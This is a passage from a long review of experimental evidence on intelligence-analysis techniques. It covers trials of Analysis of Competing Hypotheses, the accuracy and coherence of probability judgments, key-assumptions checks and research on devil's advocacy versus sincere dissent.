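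Kretz and others compared ACH with two other techniques in reports published in 2012 and 2013. The participants were 27 junior engineers with no experience of analysis. The evidence they were given first supported one hypothesis, then turned against it. Engineers using ACH did not consistently think of more hypotheses, or choose better-supported ones, than those using the other techniques. However, neither of the other techniques was mainly a way of testing hypotheses, and some engineers in the comparison groups already knew ACH and may have used it.

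In 2016, Martha Whitesmith of King's College London ran an experiment using a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons, the subject of the failure that had made the techniques popular. *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020) describes the experiment, which tested the version of ACH that the British government's Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis taught to the country's agencies. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on serial position effects, which occur when people's conclusions depend on the order in which they receive the evidence.

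Only seven of her 46 participants came from British intelligence; the others were university staff and students. An experiment of this size had about a 78% chance of detecting a large effect (a *d* of 0.8) but only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium one (0.5), so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants also rated how credible each piece of information was, and the possibility that somebody was lying influenced those ratings most. The British version of ACH left credibility out of the score, so the matrix did not account for possible deception, a central concern in intelligence work.

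### Law students and expert witnesses

Criminal investigators and courts face the same problem as intelligence analysts, since a detective with a suspect in mind may look only for evidence of guilt. Legal psychologists have also recruited more participants. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a case with a main suspect and let them ask six questions from a list of 24. Some students first received information about ACH, and the others general information about biases.

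Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him. They also rated the exonerating evidence as more important and thought him less likely to be guilty after seeing the answers. ACH did not change any of these results. The students showed no confirmation bias that ACH could have reduced, perhaps because lawyers learn to presume innocence, or because the warning about biases had already helped the comparison group. Only about a third of the students in the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

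In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) tried to induce bias in 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how German psychologists assess whether a witness's statement describes a real experience. The participants acted as experts in a case of suspected child sexual abuse. Each read a letter and a summary of a phone call from the party hiring them, which was the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The two opposing lawyers stressed the evidence for their own side. Everyone then read the same ambiguous case file.

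Half of the participants used ACH with three hypotheses: the abuse had happened, the child was deliberately lying, or other people had influenced the child's account. The online questionnaire guided them through the matrix and the counting of minuses. The other half followed normal German practice, which doesn't use a matrix but, since a 1999 Federal Court of Justice ruling, has required experts to examine and reject the alternative explanations before calling a statement credible.

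Participants then rated how credible the allegations were, from 0 to 100, and named the most compelling evidence. Neither the hiring party nor ACH had a significant effect on the ratings, which averaged between 19 and 32 in every group. The hiring party did affect which evidence participants named. The researchers scored each person's list from −1 (everything favoured the defence) to +1 (everything favoured the alleged victim). Experts working for the defence scored 0.19 lower than those working for the victim's lawyer. This gap was 0.14 among participants following normal practice and 0.23 among those using ACH. Chance could easily explain the increase, but the study found no sign of the reduction the researchers had predicted.

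Otzipka and Volbert published their hypotheses and planned analysis before the trial, so they could not choose a favourable measure afterwards. Two features limit what the result shows about ACH. The comparison group also had to consider alternatives, so the experiment tested only what the matrix and its scoring add. And the hiring party changed people's judgments so little that there was not much bias to remove. In real cases, an expert may depend on the hiring party for income, a motive that a letter in an online experiment can hardly reproduce.

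In a trial published in 2025, one of the most recent on ACH, the technique did not improve people's search for evidence or their recognition of diagnostic evidence. This fits other results from legal psychology. Simpler remedies have also done poorly against this kind of bias. Sauerland and others (2020) made participants favour whichever side hired them, then found that neither telling them to consider both sides nor giving them three alternative scenarios removed the effect. Arbiyah and others (2023) gave participants alternative scenarios before they read the case file and found a very small benefit, and only after pooling two experiments.

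### How British analysts reasoned

These experiments measured conclusions or ratings. The British trial with the four tribes of Zuma also recorded how analysts reached their conclusions. Dhami and colleagues recruited the 50 analysts during their regular training at a UK intelligence organisation. The analysts were 28 years old on average and had an average of 14 months' experience, though some had much more experience. The researchers randomly assigned half to learn ACH from the organisation's own trainers in a half-day session with exercises. The other half took the same course after the experiment.

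All 50 analysts worked on the tribe problem with pen and paper, and the researchers coded what they wrote. The researchers told the trained analysts to use ACH and gave them a list of the steps. They suggested no technique to the untrained analysts, but asked them to consider how likely all the hypotheses were, name the most diagnostic information, and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. The untrained group's instructions contain much of ACH's logic, so the trial compared the full technique with a short reminder to think critically.

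| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all four tribes as hypotheses | 23 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Listed all twelve clues | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of how diagnostic the clues were | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Counted only the evidence against each tribe | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Counted only the evidence for each tribe | 1 of 25 | 4 of 20 |
| Counted both | 19 of 25 | 16 of 20 |
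| Checked whether the conclusion would survive a change of assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Rated the clues by a consistent rule | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a final conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The totals for untrained analysts vary because the researchers could not always work out what someone had done.

Only 20% of the trained analysts followed ACH's central rule, which is to count inconsistent evidence alone. Most people in both groups combined the evidence on both sides. The paper reports that 76% of the trained analysts and 78% of the untrained did this, although its own counts give 80% for the untrained. The trained analysts had just spent half a day learning the rule and had written instructions in front of them, so they probably hadn't forgotten it. Dhami and colleagues cite an earlier report that US Army intelligence officers also resisted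 using ACH despite training and repeated instructions. Given the rule's flaws, the analysts may have had good reason not to follow it.

The clearest gain was in attention to diagnostic evidence, which 80% of the trained analysts considered, compared with 32% of the untrained. Some of this gap arose because the trained analysts' instructions required them to delete or reorder rows of the matrix, which counted as considering diagnostic evidence. The untrained analysts had to rank the clues or mention their diagnostic value without being given a method. But the trained analysts' choices were also reasonably good. Dhami and colleagues compared how these 20 trained analysts ranked the clues with a mathematical measure of how much each clue should reduce uncertainty, and found an average rank correlation of 0.63. Training also helped analysts notice all the evidence.

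Eighteen of the trained analysts completed ACH's last step, listing 68 future signs to watch for. Of these, 22 would support their conclusion, 19 would count against it, and 27 could do either. The analysts looked for both confirming and disconfirming evidence, but made no special effort to prove themselves wrong.

The last two rows of the table are the least favourable to ACH. Only one trained analyst rated all the clues by a consistent rule, and nine gave a final answer that their own matrix did not support. Heuer told analysts to decide for themselves rather than let the matrix decide, so a mismatch might be a considered judgment. But a supervisor reading the matrix would misunderstand how the analyst reached the conclusion. The trained analysts were also no more likely than the others to identify the right tribe.

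Fourteen of the untrained analysts drew up a matrix like Heuer's without being told to, which suggests that the format comes naturally, but it may not be the best layout. In a later experiment, 161 staff and students at a British university saw twelve items of evidence, each labelled as consistent or inconsistent with each of two hypotheses. Anyone who counted only the favourable evidence would choose hypothesis A, while anyone who took the contrary evidence into account would choose B. Some participants saw an ordinary ACH matrix, some saw the same matrix turned so that the hypotheses were rows, and some read the information as text. Most people in the ordinary matrix group and in the text group chose A, but most in the turned matrix group chose B.

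One explanation is that people are used to reading from left to right, and the turned matrix puts everything about one hypothesis on a single line. The evidence comes from one choice about one artificial problem, and the participants were mostly young women at university, so it would be rash to redesign agencies' forms because of it. The result still counts against the idea that setting out the evidence in Heuer's matrix is enough to correct for confirmation bias.

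### How biased are analysts to begin with?

The case for ACH assumes that analysts show confirmation bias. Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner found good evidence that some do in a 1989 experiment, which Cheikes and colleagues later set out to replicate. They asked pairs of US Army intelligence analysts to estimate which of three routes an enemy would take. The analysts then received three batches of reports, each with three items supporting each of the two most likely routes and nine neutral items. Although the new evidence was balanced, the analysts' confidence in their first choice was generally high and tended to rise. They usually recognised when reports contradicted their choice, but gave those reports less weight, often treated them as neutral, and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception.

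Analysts did better in more recent experiments. In the British trial, only 4 of the 20 untrained analysts whose method was clear relied on favourable evidence alone. Sixty-two Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked on problems like the university participants' two-hypothesis task. About 19% relied only on favourable evidence, 15% relied only on contrary evidence, and 66% used both. On one problem given to both the Dutch group and the university participants, 57% of the university participants had relied on favourable evidence alone.

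The Dutch analysts' responses to credibility also bear on Heuer's rule. When the researchers changed how credible the evidence was, so that a different hypothesis became the better choice, 98% of those who used both favourable and contrary evidence changed their answer, compared with three of the nine who counted only contrary evidence. Nine people are too few for a reliable figure, but the result doesn't support the idea that ignoring favourable evidence makes analysts more careful.

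Dhami and colleagues conclude from the British trial that not all untrained analysts have the bias ACH is meant to correct. A survey of 113 British analysts offers weaker support. They reported using careful, deliberate strategies at least as often as quick, intuitive ones, but such self-reports do not answer Heuer's argument that people cannot see their own biases.

The older and newer experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they gave analysts different tasks. In the Army and USS Iowa experiments, participants had to judge for themselves how strongly each report counted, and those judgments were biased. The Dutch analysts saw evidence that was already labelled, and the British analysts had exact percentages. Both groups could still show bias by counting only the favourable evidence, but they had little opportunity to discount a report because it was unwelcome. Real intelligence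 reports do not come with labels, so we can learn little about the error that Tolcott and his colleagues found from the good performance of untrained analysts in the newer experiments.

Experience may reduce the bias without removing it. In the USS Iowa experiment, the correlation between earlier beliefs and later ratings was 0.23 for people who had worked as analysts and 0.47 for the rest. In *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, however, Whitesmith pooled earlier research on order effects and found no compelling evidence that these effects, or confirmation bias, work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere. She thought order effects probably depend on the amount of information, reliance on memory and whether people must justify their judgments. The first two factors support Heuer's advice to put the evidence in a table, though not his way of scoring it.

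### Why the results are hard to combine

Researchers have used "confirmation bias" to mean several different behaviours. Cheikes and colleagues measured how much earlier beliefs affected the rating of new evidence. Maegherman and colleagues studied which questions people asked, and Otzipka and Volbert studied which evidence people found compelling. Dhami and colleagues examined whether analysts added up only the favourable evidence. A technique could improve one of these behaviours and leave the others unchanged, so an average across the experiments would not mean much.

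Some of the measures are also affected by things other than bias. Suppose one participant in the USS Iowa experiment trusts the Navy's laboratory tests and another does not. The first will favour whatever cause the early tests support and give a high rating to later tests that support the same cause. Both judgments follow from a defensible opinion about the tests, but they would add to the correlation that the researchers took as a sign of bias.

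Small samples make it hard to interpret a result of no difference. An experiment comparing two averages needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect, and almost 400 for a small one. The USS Iowa experiment had 12 in each group and the British trial had 25. Of the experiments on the whole technique, only the two larger legal ones could reliably have detected a medium effect, and neither included working intelligence analysts. A large benefit for analysts looks unlikely, since several experiments failed to find one, but nobody has ruled out a small one.

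People who should have been using ACH often weren't, and people in the comparison groups often did something like it, so advocates can fairly say that such trials tell us little about the technique as Heuer designed it. But for an agency choosing how to train its staff, the effect of teaching ACH matters more than the effect of following it perfectly, and in the British trial the agency's own trainers taught it. Longer training might produce better results, but the only evidence on this is a pilot study, reported by Otzipka and Volbert, in which a practice case and feedback brought no additional benefit.

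None of the larger experiments tested the step that Heuer cared about most, thinking of the right hypothesis. The researchers gave participants the hypotheses, such as the three causes of the explosion, the four tribes, or the three explanations of a child's statement. Only the engineers in Kretz's experiments had to come up with their own, and ACH gave them no consistent advantage. Dhami and colleagues argue that a technique that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. This is reasonable for the scoring, which depends on clear evidence, but less convincing for the matrix as a memory aid, because a tidy problem with twelve clues doesn't strain memory much.

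Training can reduce confirmation bias. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which a single session with a video game lowered it immediately and for at least two months afterwards. The game measured each player's bias, explained it with examples, and gave the player practice with personal feedback. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report in *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts* that training also reduced the bias in professionals who assess risks to their country.

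## Does it make probability judgments more accurate or more consistent?

An analyst can weigh evidence fairly and still reach the wrong answer, so agencies also need to know whether ACH makes judgments more accurate. Few researchers have measured this, because it requires a problem with a known answer, which the British trial had. After working on the four-tribes problem, the 50 analysts estimated the probability that the prisoner belonged to each tribe. Mandel and colleagues compared these estimates with the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, which makes Conda the most probable tribe, at 46%.

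### The British analysts' answers

The table combines their results with those that Dhami and colleagues took from the analysts' written work. The last column, *p*, is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. A result is significant when *p* is below .05.

| Outcome | Trained in ACH | Untrained | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) | .85 |
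| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points | .14 |
| Correlation between the analyst's ranking of the tribes and the correct one | .29 | .24 | .78 |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% | .13 |
| Correlation between ratings of the clues and their real value | .68 | .17 | below .001 |
| Final conclusion matched the analyst's own scoring | 16 of 25 (64%) | 16 of 16 (100%) | .007 |

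ACH made almost no difference to the choice of tribe, and neither group did well. Of the 49 answers, 17 correctly named Conda. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, and it would produce a result at least this good about 8% of the time.

Mean absolute error, the gap between an analyst's probability and the correct one averaged over the four tribes, was 0.26 (26 percentage points) with ACH and 0.21 without. The effect size (*d* = 0.43) is nearly medium and favours the untrained analysts, but the difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 2 points in ACH's favour to 11 points against it. The trial gives no sign that ACH improved accuracy, but it doesn't prove that ACH reduced it, so Mandel and colleagues' claim that ACH "can impede the quality of intelligence assessments"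 is stronger than this result allows.

Both groups did better than random numbers, which would be 33 points off on average. But an analyst who gave each tribe 25% would have been only 13.5 points off, and one who copied the population shares would have been 9.5 points off. These comparisons are a little unfair to the analysts because average error favors cautious answers. Giving every tribe 25% doesn't single out a tribe, and the population shares point to Dengo, which is wrong. The comparisons still show how much accuracy the analysts lost by neglecting the size of the tribes. Only 3 of the 25 trained analysts used the base rates, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones.

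Heuer arguably designed ACH to rank hypotheses, not to produce probabilities, so Mandel and colleagues also compared analysts' rankings of the tribes with the correct order. Trained and untrained analysts were again about equally accurate. Only one of the 25 trained analysts put all four tribes in the right order, as did two of the 16 untrained analysts who had ranked them all. Twenty of the trained analysts had at least two tribes tied, compared with three of those 16. Ties are a likely result of ACH's scoring, which can give all four tribes a score of −7.

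### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

The prisoner belongs to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should add up to 100%. They added up to 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the ACH group. Both totals are too far above 100% to be due to chance, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

The analysts also gave probabilities that the prisoner was hostile (an Acanda or a Conda) or friendly (a Bango or a Dengo). These two figures added up to 98% without ACH and 95% with it, close to the correct 100%. But when the analysts judged the four tribes one at a time, their probabilities added up to far more than 100%. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, in which people give a possibility more total probability when they consider its parts separately. For example, an analyst might think the prisoner 50% likely to be hostile, then give Acanda 35% and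 Conda 45%. Across both groups, the probabilities for the tribes exceeded those for the groups by 56 points without ACH and 82 points with it, although this difference was not significant either (*p* = .08).

ACH may lead analysts to give probabilities that add up to more than 100%, because an analyst who sees few marks against a tribe may call it probable without lowering the figures for the other tribes.

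Coherence matters partly because incoherence limits how accurate a set of probabilities can be. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* explains that perfectly accurate probabilities must be coherent, and that under reasonable measures of accuracy, any incoherent set can be replaced by a coherent one that is more accurate whatever turns out to be true. For example, if an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%. Subtracting five percentage points from each makes them coherent and reduces the sum of their squared errors by the same amount whichever tribe the prisoner comes from.

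Coherent judgments can still be inaccurate. An analyst who gives Acanda a probability of 100% and the others 0% is coherent but probably wrong. Evidence is mixed on whether more coherent people are also better judges. Mandel and colleagues cite research in which the best forecasters of world events were more coherent than ordinary forecasters on unrelated problems. But Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found that coherence did not distinguish better performers from worse ones among their university participants and Dutch military analysts.

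In the British trial, incoherence accounted for most of ACH's apparent disadvantage. Overestimating the tribes' combined probability produced 73% of the ACH group's error and 50% of the other group's, a significant difference (*p* = .04). When the researchers adjusted everyone's probabilities to add up to 100%, the accuracy gap between the groups shrank to about one point.

### Better ratings, the same answers

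ACH did help analysts recognise which clues were useful. After the problem, everyone rated the usefulness of each of the twelve clues, and Mandel and colleagues compared the ratings with probability gain, which measures how much a clue raises the chance of guessing correctly. An analyst who knows only the population shares should guess Dengo and will be right 45% of the time. An analyst who also learns whether the prisoner is under 40 should guess Dengo for a younger man and Bango for an older one, and will be right 58.5% of the time, a gain of 13.5 points. Dengo is the best guess whether or not the prisoner uses social media, so that clue has a probability gain of zero.

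The average correlation between analysts' ratings of the clues and the clues' real value was .68 with ACH and .17 without it. The effect size was 1.59, about twice the conventional threshold for a large effect, and the researchers had predicted such an improvement. ACH makes analysts compare each clue across all the hypotheses, which lets them see that age separates the tribes sharply and clothing barely does.

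The better ratings did not lead to better probabilities. Among the untrained analysts, those who rated the clues well also tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −.42). Among those using ACH, the correlation was only −.10. The researchers had not expected this and asked others to try to reproduce it. One possible explanation is that ACH focuses analysts on the rows of the matrix, one item of evidence at a time, and combines the scores in each column with a crude sum. An analyst may notice that age is far more informative than clothing, but must still score each clue as 0, −1 or −2 for each tribe, which discards much of that knowledge.

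Advocates also expect a written procedure to make reasoning more consistent, but the trained analysts were less likely than the others to follow their own scoring. An untrained analyst who invents a simple scoring rule probably trusts it, whereas a trained analyst whose four columns tie has to decide some other way.

Dhami and colleagues found that consistent analysts were more often right. Four of the five who rated the clues by a consistent rule chose the correct tribe, Conda, compared with 9 of the 29 who did not. Among those who added up the evidence in the same way for every tribe, 12 of 31 chose Conda, compared with 2 of the 9 who did not. The paper reports both differences as significant, but it uses a test meant for paired observations. With an ordinary test for separate groups, the first difference falls just short of significance and the second is far from significant.

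### What the trial could detect

A trial with 25 people in each group has only about a 41% chance of detecting a medium effect. ACH could therefore have made analysts moderately better or moderately worse without producing a significant result. The participants also came from one organisation, and most were new to the job, so the trial provides little evidence about how ACH affects analysts with twenty years of experience.

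Both groups performed poorly, which made it harder to detect whether one reasoned better than the other. Jon Baron, who gave the researchers feedback, scaled each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% and then assigned them to the tribes in every possible order. The average error was 16 points for these shuffled answers and 13 for the real ones. The analysts' probabilities were about the right size, but they were little help in telling which tribes were more probable.

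Mandel and colleagues thought this poor performance might matter more than the comparison between analysts who used ACH and those who did not. The analysts had complete, accurate information about a problem that was arguably much easier than their usual work, and most could not use it properly with or without ACH. This weakens the case both for ACH as a remedy and for leaving analysts to their intuition.

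### Other tests of accuracy

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) reports a later experiment in which people playing the part of analysts judged the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using ACH. The experiment also tested a method based on Bayes' rule that breaks the calculation into parts. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people deal with correlated evidence, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent.

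The second method's failure suggests that proposals to fix ACH with better arithmetic may not improve on intuition if people must still estimate the probabilities and account for overlapping evidence without help.

The researchers also averaged the judgments of several people. The averages were more accurate when they used the judgments made before ACH, and the gap widened as the groups grew. Averaging tends to cancel out errors that differ from person to person, so the error left in a large group's average is mostly error that its members share. The gap may have widened because ACH pushed people towards the same mistakes, which would matter to an agency that trains all its analysts in the same technique.

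Kristan Wheaton published another comparison in 2014, without peer review, in which he gave groups different amounts of help with ACH. The group that did not use ACH was the most accurate, but Mandel and colleagues warn that he reported too little information to interpret the result with confidence.

The most favourable evidence comes from older work that Robert Folker, a master sergeant in the US Air Force, published in January 2000. He tested analysts at the joint intelligence centres that serve American regional commands. According to Artner and colleagues, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved the analysts' accuracy in one of two experiments. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported Folker's conclusion that intelligence analysis had a neglected scientific side and would benefit from more structured methods.

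Unlike most later researchers, Folker measured whether participants got the answer right, and his participants were working analysts. His result is a reason to think that structured reasoning can sometimes help. But even if a method had no effect, two independent tests would produce at least one significant difference about 10% of the time. His method was also structured hypothesis testing in general, so the gain does not show that Heuer's rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis works.

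### Do tidy problems resemble intelligence work?

Supporters of ACH can object that intelligence analysts never face a problem like the one about the four tribes. Real hypotheses are incomplete and overlap, sources lie, and analysts aren't given figures such as the percentage of a hostile tribe that uses social media. Mandel and colleagues accept that their task was unrealistic in these ways. Like Dhami and colleagues, they reply that a method that failed on an easy problem is unlikely to help with a harder one, and they think it might do more harm in real intelligence work.

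This reply does not account for the information that the trained analysts lost when they had to convert exact percentages into a five-step scale, which may have put ACH at a disadvantage. The untrained analysts were free to use the exact percentages. Eight of them added up the percentages for each tribe or did something similar, which is not Bayes' rule but does use the figures. Analysts seldom have such precise figures in ordinary intelligence work, so the trial may exaggerate any harm that ACH does.

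Experiments with tidy tasks also don't test the agencies' main claim for ACH. The US government's 2009 edition of *A Tradecraft Primer* calls the technique highly effective when there is a large amount of data to absorb. Mandel and colleagues point out that the handbook cites no evidence for this. The trial used only twelve clues, so it can't refute the claim either.

Karvetski and Mandel ran an experiment to meet part of the objection. They asked 227 Canadians with university degrees, recruited through an online panel, to imagine working for a law enforcement agency. In each of six cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check, which described the suspect as "likely" or "highly likely" to be one or the other, and statements from two informants. Each informant had a grade on a NATO scale, with a letter for the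 source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. A1 means that the source is completely reliable and the information completely credible, while F3 means that the source's reliability cannot be judged and the information is only possibly true.

These cases have no correct answer, so the researchers measured coherence. Before seeing any cases, participants said what probability each phrase and grade meant to them, which gave each person their own benchmark. Suppose a participant takes "likely" to mean 75%, F3 to mean 55% and A1 to mean 95%. In one case, the background check says the suspect is likely to be a street artist, an F3 informant agrees, and an A1 informant says he is a gang member. The odds in favour of a street artist start at 3 to 1. The F3 report multiplies them by 55/45, to about 3.7 to 1, and the A1 report multiplies them by 5/95, to about 0.19 to 1. By this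 participant's own standards, the suspect is 84% likely to be a gang member. If the participant answers 70% for gang member and 40% for street artist, the answer correctly favours gang member but is too cautious, and the two figures add up to 110%.

About half of the participants followed the version of ACH in a popular software tool. They rated each item of evidence for credibility and relevance, then for its consistency with each hypothesis, and added up the weighted inconsistency scores. The others just read the case and gave their probabilities.

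ACH brought no advantage on any of the measures:

- Participants recommended the hypothesis they had called more probable in an average of 74% of cases, with no significant difference between the groups.
- Their two probabilities added up to between 113% and 121%, depending on the type of case, whether or not they used ACH.
- Both groups were equally far from their personal benchmarks and too cautious. Their answers were 13 points from an even chance on average, when their own readings of the evidence implied 33.
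- Every case had a mirror image, with the roles of gang member and street artist swapped, so a consistent judge would swap the probabilities too. The answers to paired cases differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a small effect that narrowly missed significance (*p* = .051).

The researchers also examined how the ACH group scored worthless evidence. When participants judged an informant's claim to be no better than a coin toss, they should have scored it equally for both hypotheses. Instead, they scored it in favour of whatever the informant had said, giving it about a third of the weight they gave evidence they considered certain. The participants without ACH did not rate the evidence, so there is no way to tell whether they made the same mistake.

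This experiment was large enough to have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.37 between groups. ACH's failure to help therefore does not depend on exact percentages or perfectly reliable evidence. But the participants were not analysts, and they learned ACH from a single slide and on-screen instructions. Each case had only three items of evidence, so the matrix was also of little use as a memory aid.

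Karvetski and Mandel suggest that ACH may harm the best analysts most, by diverting their attention from the problem to the procedure, and may help the worst analysts somewhat. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Another result makes it less likely that these measures are simply too insensitive to detect a difference. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts similar probability problems before and immediately after a brief lesson on how to lay out the information. Their probabilities became more coherent, and the share who always chose the option they had called more probable rose from 53% to 83%. Brief teaching can therefore improve coherence on tidy problems, but nobody has shown that the improvement lasts or carries over to analysts' ordinary work.

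More realistic tests are harder to score for accuracy, because researchers seldom know the right answer to a real intelligence question. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques*, for example, describes a large study in which professional analysts wrote reports in groups using another structured technique. The researchers assessed how well reasoned the reports were, but a well-reasoned report can still be wrong. Agencies could measure accuracy on real questions by having some analysts forecast with ACH and others without it, then scoring both groups once the outcomes were known.

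The realism objection applies to ACH's rivals as well. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) reject the common defence that even an imperfect structured technique is better than nothing. But they warn that methods that succeed in forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, may work less well in practice, and they want the agencies to test those methods too.

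## Is there evidence for key-assumptions checks, devil's advocacy and other techniques?

Researchers have tested ACH more closely than most other structured techniques. Many of the experiments relevant to the others come from business and psychology researchers who were thinking of company boards or project teams. These experiments mostly measured how confident people felt, how many ideas they produced or how sound a plan looked, and few could show whether people's judgments were correct.

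### The key-assumptions check

IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, an informal guide that follows a textbook by Sarah Beebe and Randolph Pherson, divides the technique into four steps. The analyst gathers a group that includes outsiders, who are more likely to notice an assumption that a whole office shares. The group writes the assumptions on a whiteboard and criticises them. It then sorts them as supported, uncertain or unsupported, and finally refines the list.

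Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper that took this further. The paper identified four assumptions beneath a widely shared judgment. For each one, it set out the evidence on both sides, the gaps in the information, any signs that the assumption had once been true but no longer was, and what would follow if it was wrong. An appendix recorded the level of confidence in each assumption, who disagreed, and how much the conclusion depended on it.

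The table shows what a key-assumptions check might have produced for the 2002 judgment that Iraq had begun to rebuild its nuclear programme. The exercise is invented, but it draws on the evidence and arguments described earlier.

| Assumption | For | Against | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes for centrifuges | The tubes were of high strength, and CIA analysts thought they would serve as rotors | The Energy Department's specialists thought them a poor fit; their dimensions matched a rocket Iraq already made | Uncertain |
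| Iraq hid the purchase because its purpose was nuclear | A secret weapons programme would need secret purchases | Sanctions barred Iraq from importing the tubes for rockets too | Unsupported |
| Saddam Hussein would obstruct inspectors only if he had something to hide | Obstruction cost him a great deal politically | He may have wanted his neighbours to fear weapons he no longer had | Uncertain |
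| Iraq still behaved as it had before the 1991 war, when it did have a secret nuclear programme | Agencies had underestimated Iraq before | Years of sanctions and inspections might have changed its plans | Uncertain |

The first two assumptions are either both true or both false, and without them the judgment rests on a reading of one man's motives and on Iraq's record. The CIA authors' extra question, whether an assumption used to be true, matters most for the last row. An office that had done all this might still have thought a revival likely, as the Department of Energy did without relying on the tubes, but it would have had less reason to sound sure.

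The table also makes the technique look better than it is, because the people who chose its assumptions knew which ones had failed. The agencies were already arguing about the tubes in 2002, so a check would have told them little about those. Few people questioned the assumption about Saddam Hussein, and an office that shared it could have left it off the whiteboard or marked it "supported". Teaching examples have the same weakness. mattdot's *Key Assumptions Check*, a page on a personal website, applies the technique to the Washington sniper case. Investigators assumed that the sniper was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. The check shows that the suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans. Three of the assumptions were false, and the writer already knew that the sniper was Black, had an accomplice and drove a blue Chevrolet.

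Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of the key-assumptions check. Product on Purpose's *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping*, a guide to the version product designers use, states that no controlled or comparative study has isolated the technique and shown that it improves accuracy or decisions. Artner and colleagues earlier found little or no evidence on whether any particular technique reduces the errors it targets.

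The researchers' reading of finished intelligence is the nearest substitute. They thought that the few papers with an explicit assumptions check were particularly clear about which statements were assumptions and which were judgments. That clarity is to be expected in a paper organised around a list of assumptions, and it doesn't show that the judgments were any better. They also found that many documents from the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, listed key assumptions at the start but offered no alternative hypotheses. One Council memo relied on a crucial assumption that the researchers thought was open to challenge.

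A key-assumptions check would not be hard to test. Researchers could give analysts a case containing a plausible but false assumption, have half of them run the check, and count how many in each group spot the false assumption and reach the right answer.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Devil's advocacy has a much longer experimental record. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) had groups of middle managers make strategic plans by seeking consensus, using a devil's advocate, or using dialectical inquiry, in which members debate two plans built on opposite assumptions. Groups that used either of the last two methods made better decisions than the consensus groups, and their members reported rethinking their own assumptions more. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* summarises earlier research in which both methods also worked better than relying on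 unchallenged expert advice. A 1990 review by Schwenk, which De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite, found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not.

These results come from comparing an assigned critic with no critic. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. The other people's arguments were all scripted. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two others also preferred a low award. A third person either agreed or argued for a high award. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The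 dissenter made the same arguments in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted the thoughts and noted whether each was the participant's own or a paraphrase of someone else's. People who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of ways to support their original view, while those who had faced a sincere dissenter gave more thought to other possibilities.

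One explanation was that participants did not know what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this by telling some participants that the advocate privately held the view being argued, telling others that the advocate privately rejected it, and telling the rest nothing about the advocate's beliefs. They also counted and graded the solutions people proposed, instead of counting thoughts. The sincere dissenter produced better results than all three kinds of devil's advocate. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that someone who truly believes something different stimulates our thinking, but that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

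A separate experiment with 201 employees and managers directly examined confirmation bias. The researchers formed groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or disagreed, and had some groups use devil's advocacy. They then observed whether the groups looked mainly for information supporting the option they favoured. Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy did.

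The two bodies of research are consistent if an assigned critic is usually better than no critic but worse than someone who really disagrees. But an assigned critic doesn't always help. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which devil's advocacy sometimes made people more confident in the hypothesis they already preferred. A group that has answered an assigned critic may feel that it has tested its view, even though the critic wasn't trying to win the argument.

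An agency should therefore look for someone who disagrees before it assigns someone to argue as devil's advocate. Its readers also need to know whether the disagreement was real. Artner and colleagues reviewed a CIA paper built on a Team A/Team B exercise, in which two groups each argue for a different conclusion, and complained that the paper did not make clear whether the analysts really disagreed or were only following the technique.

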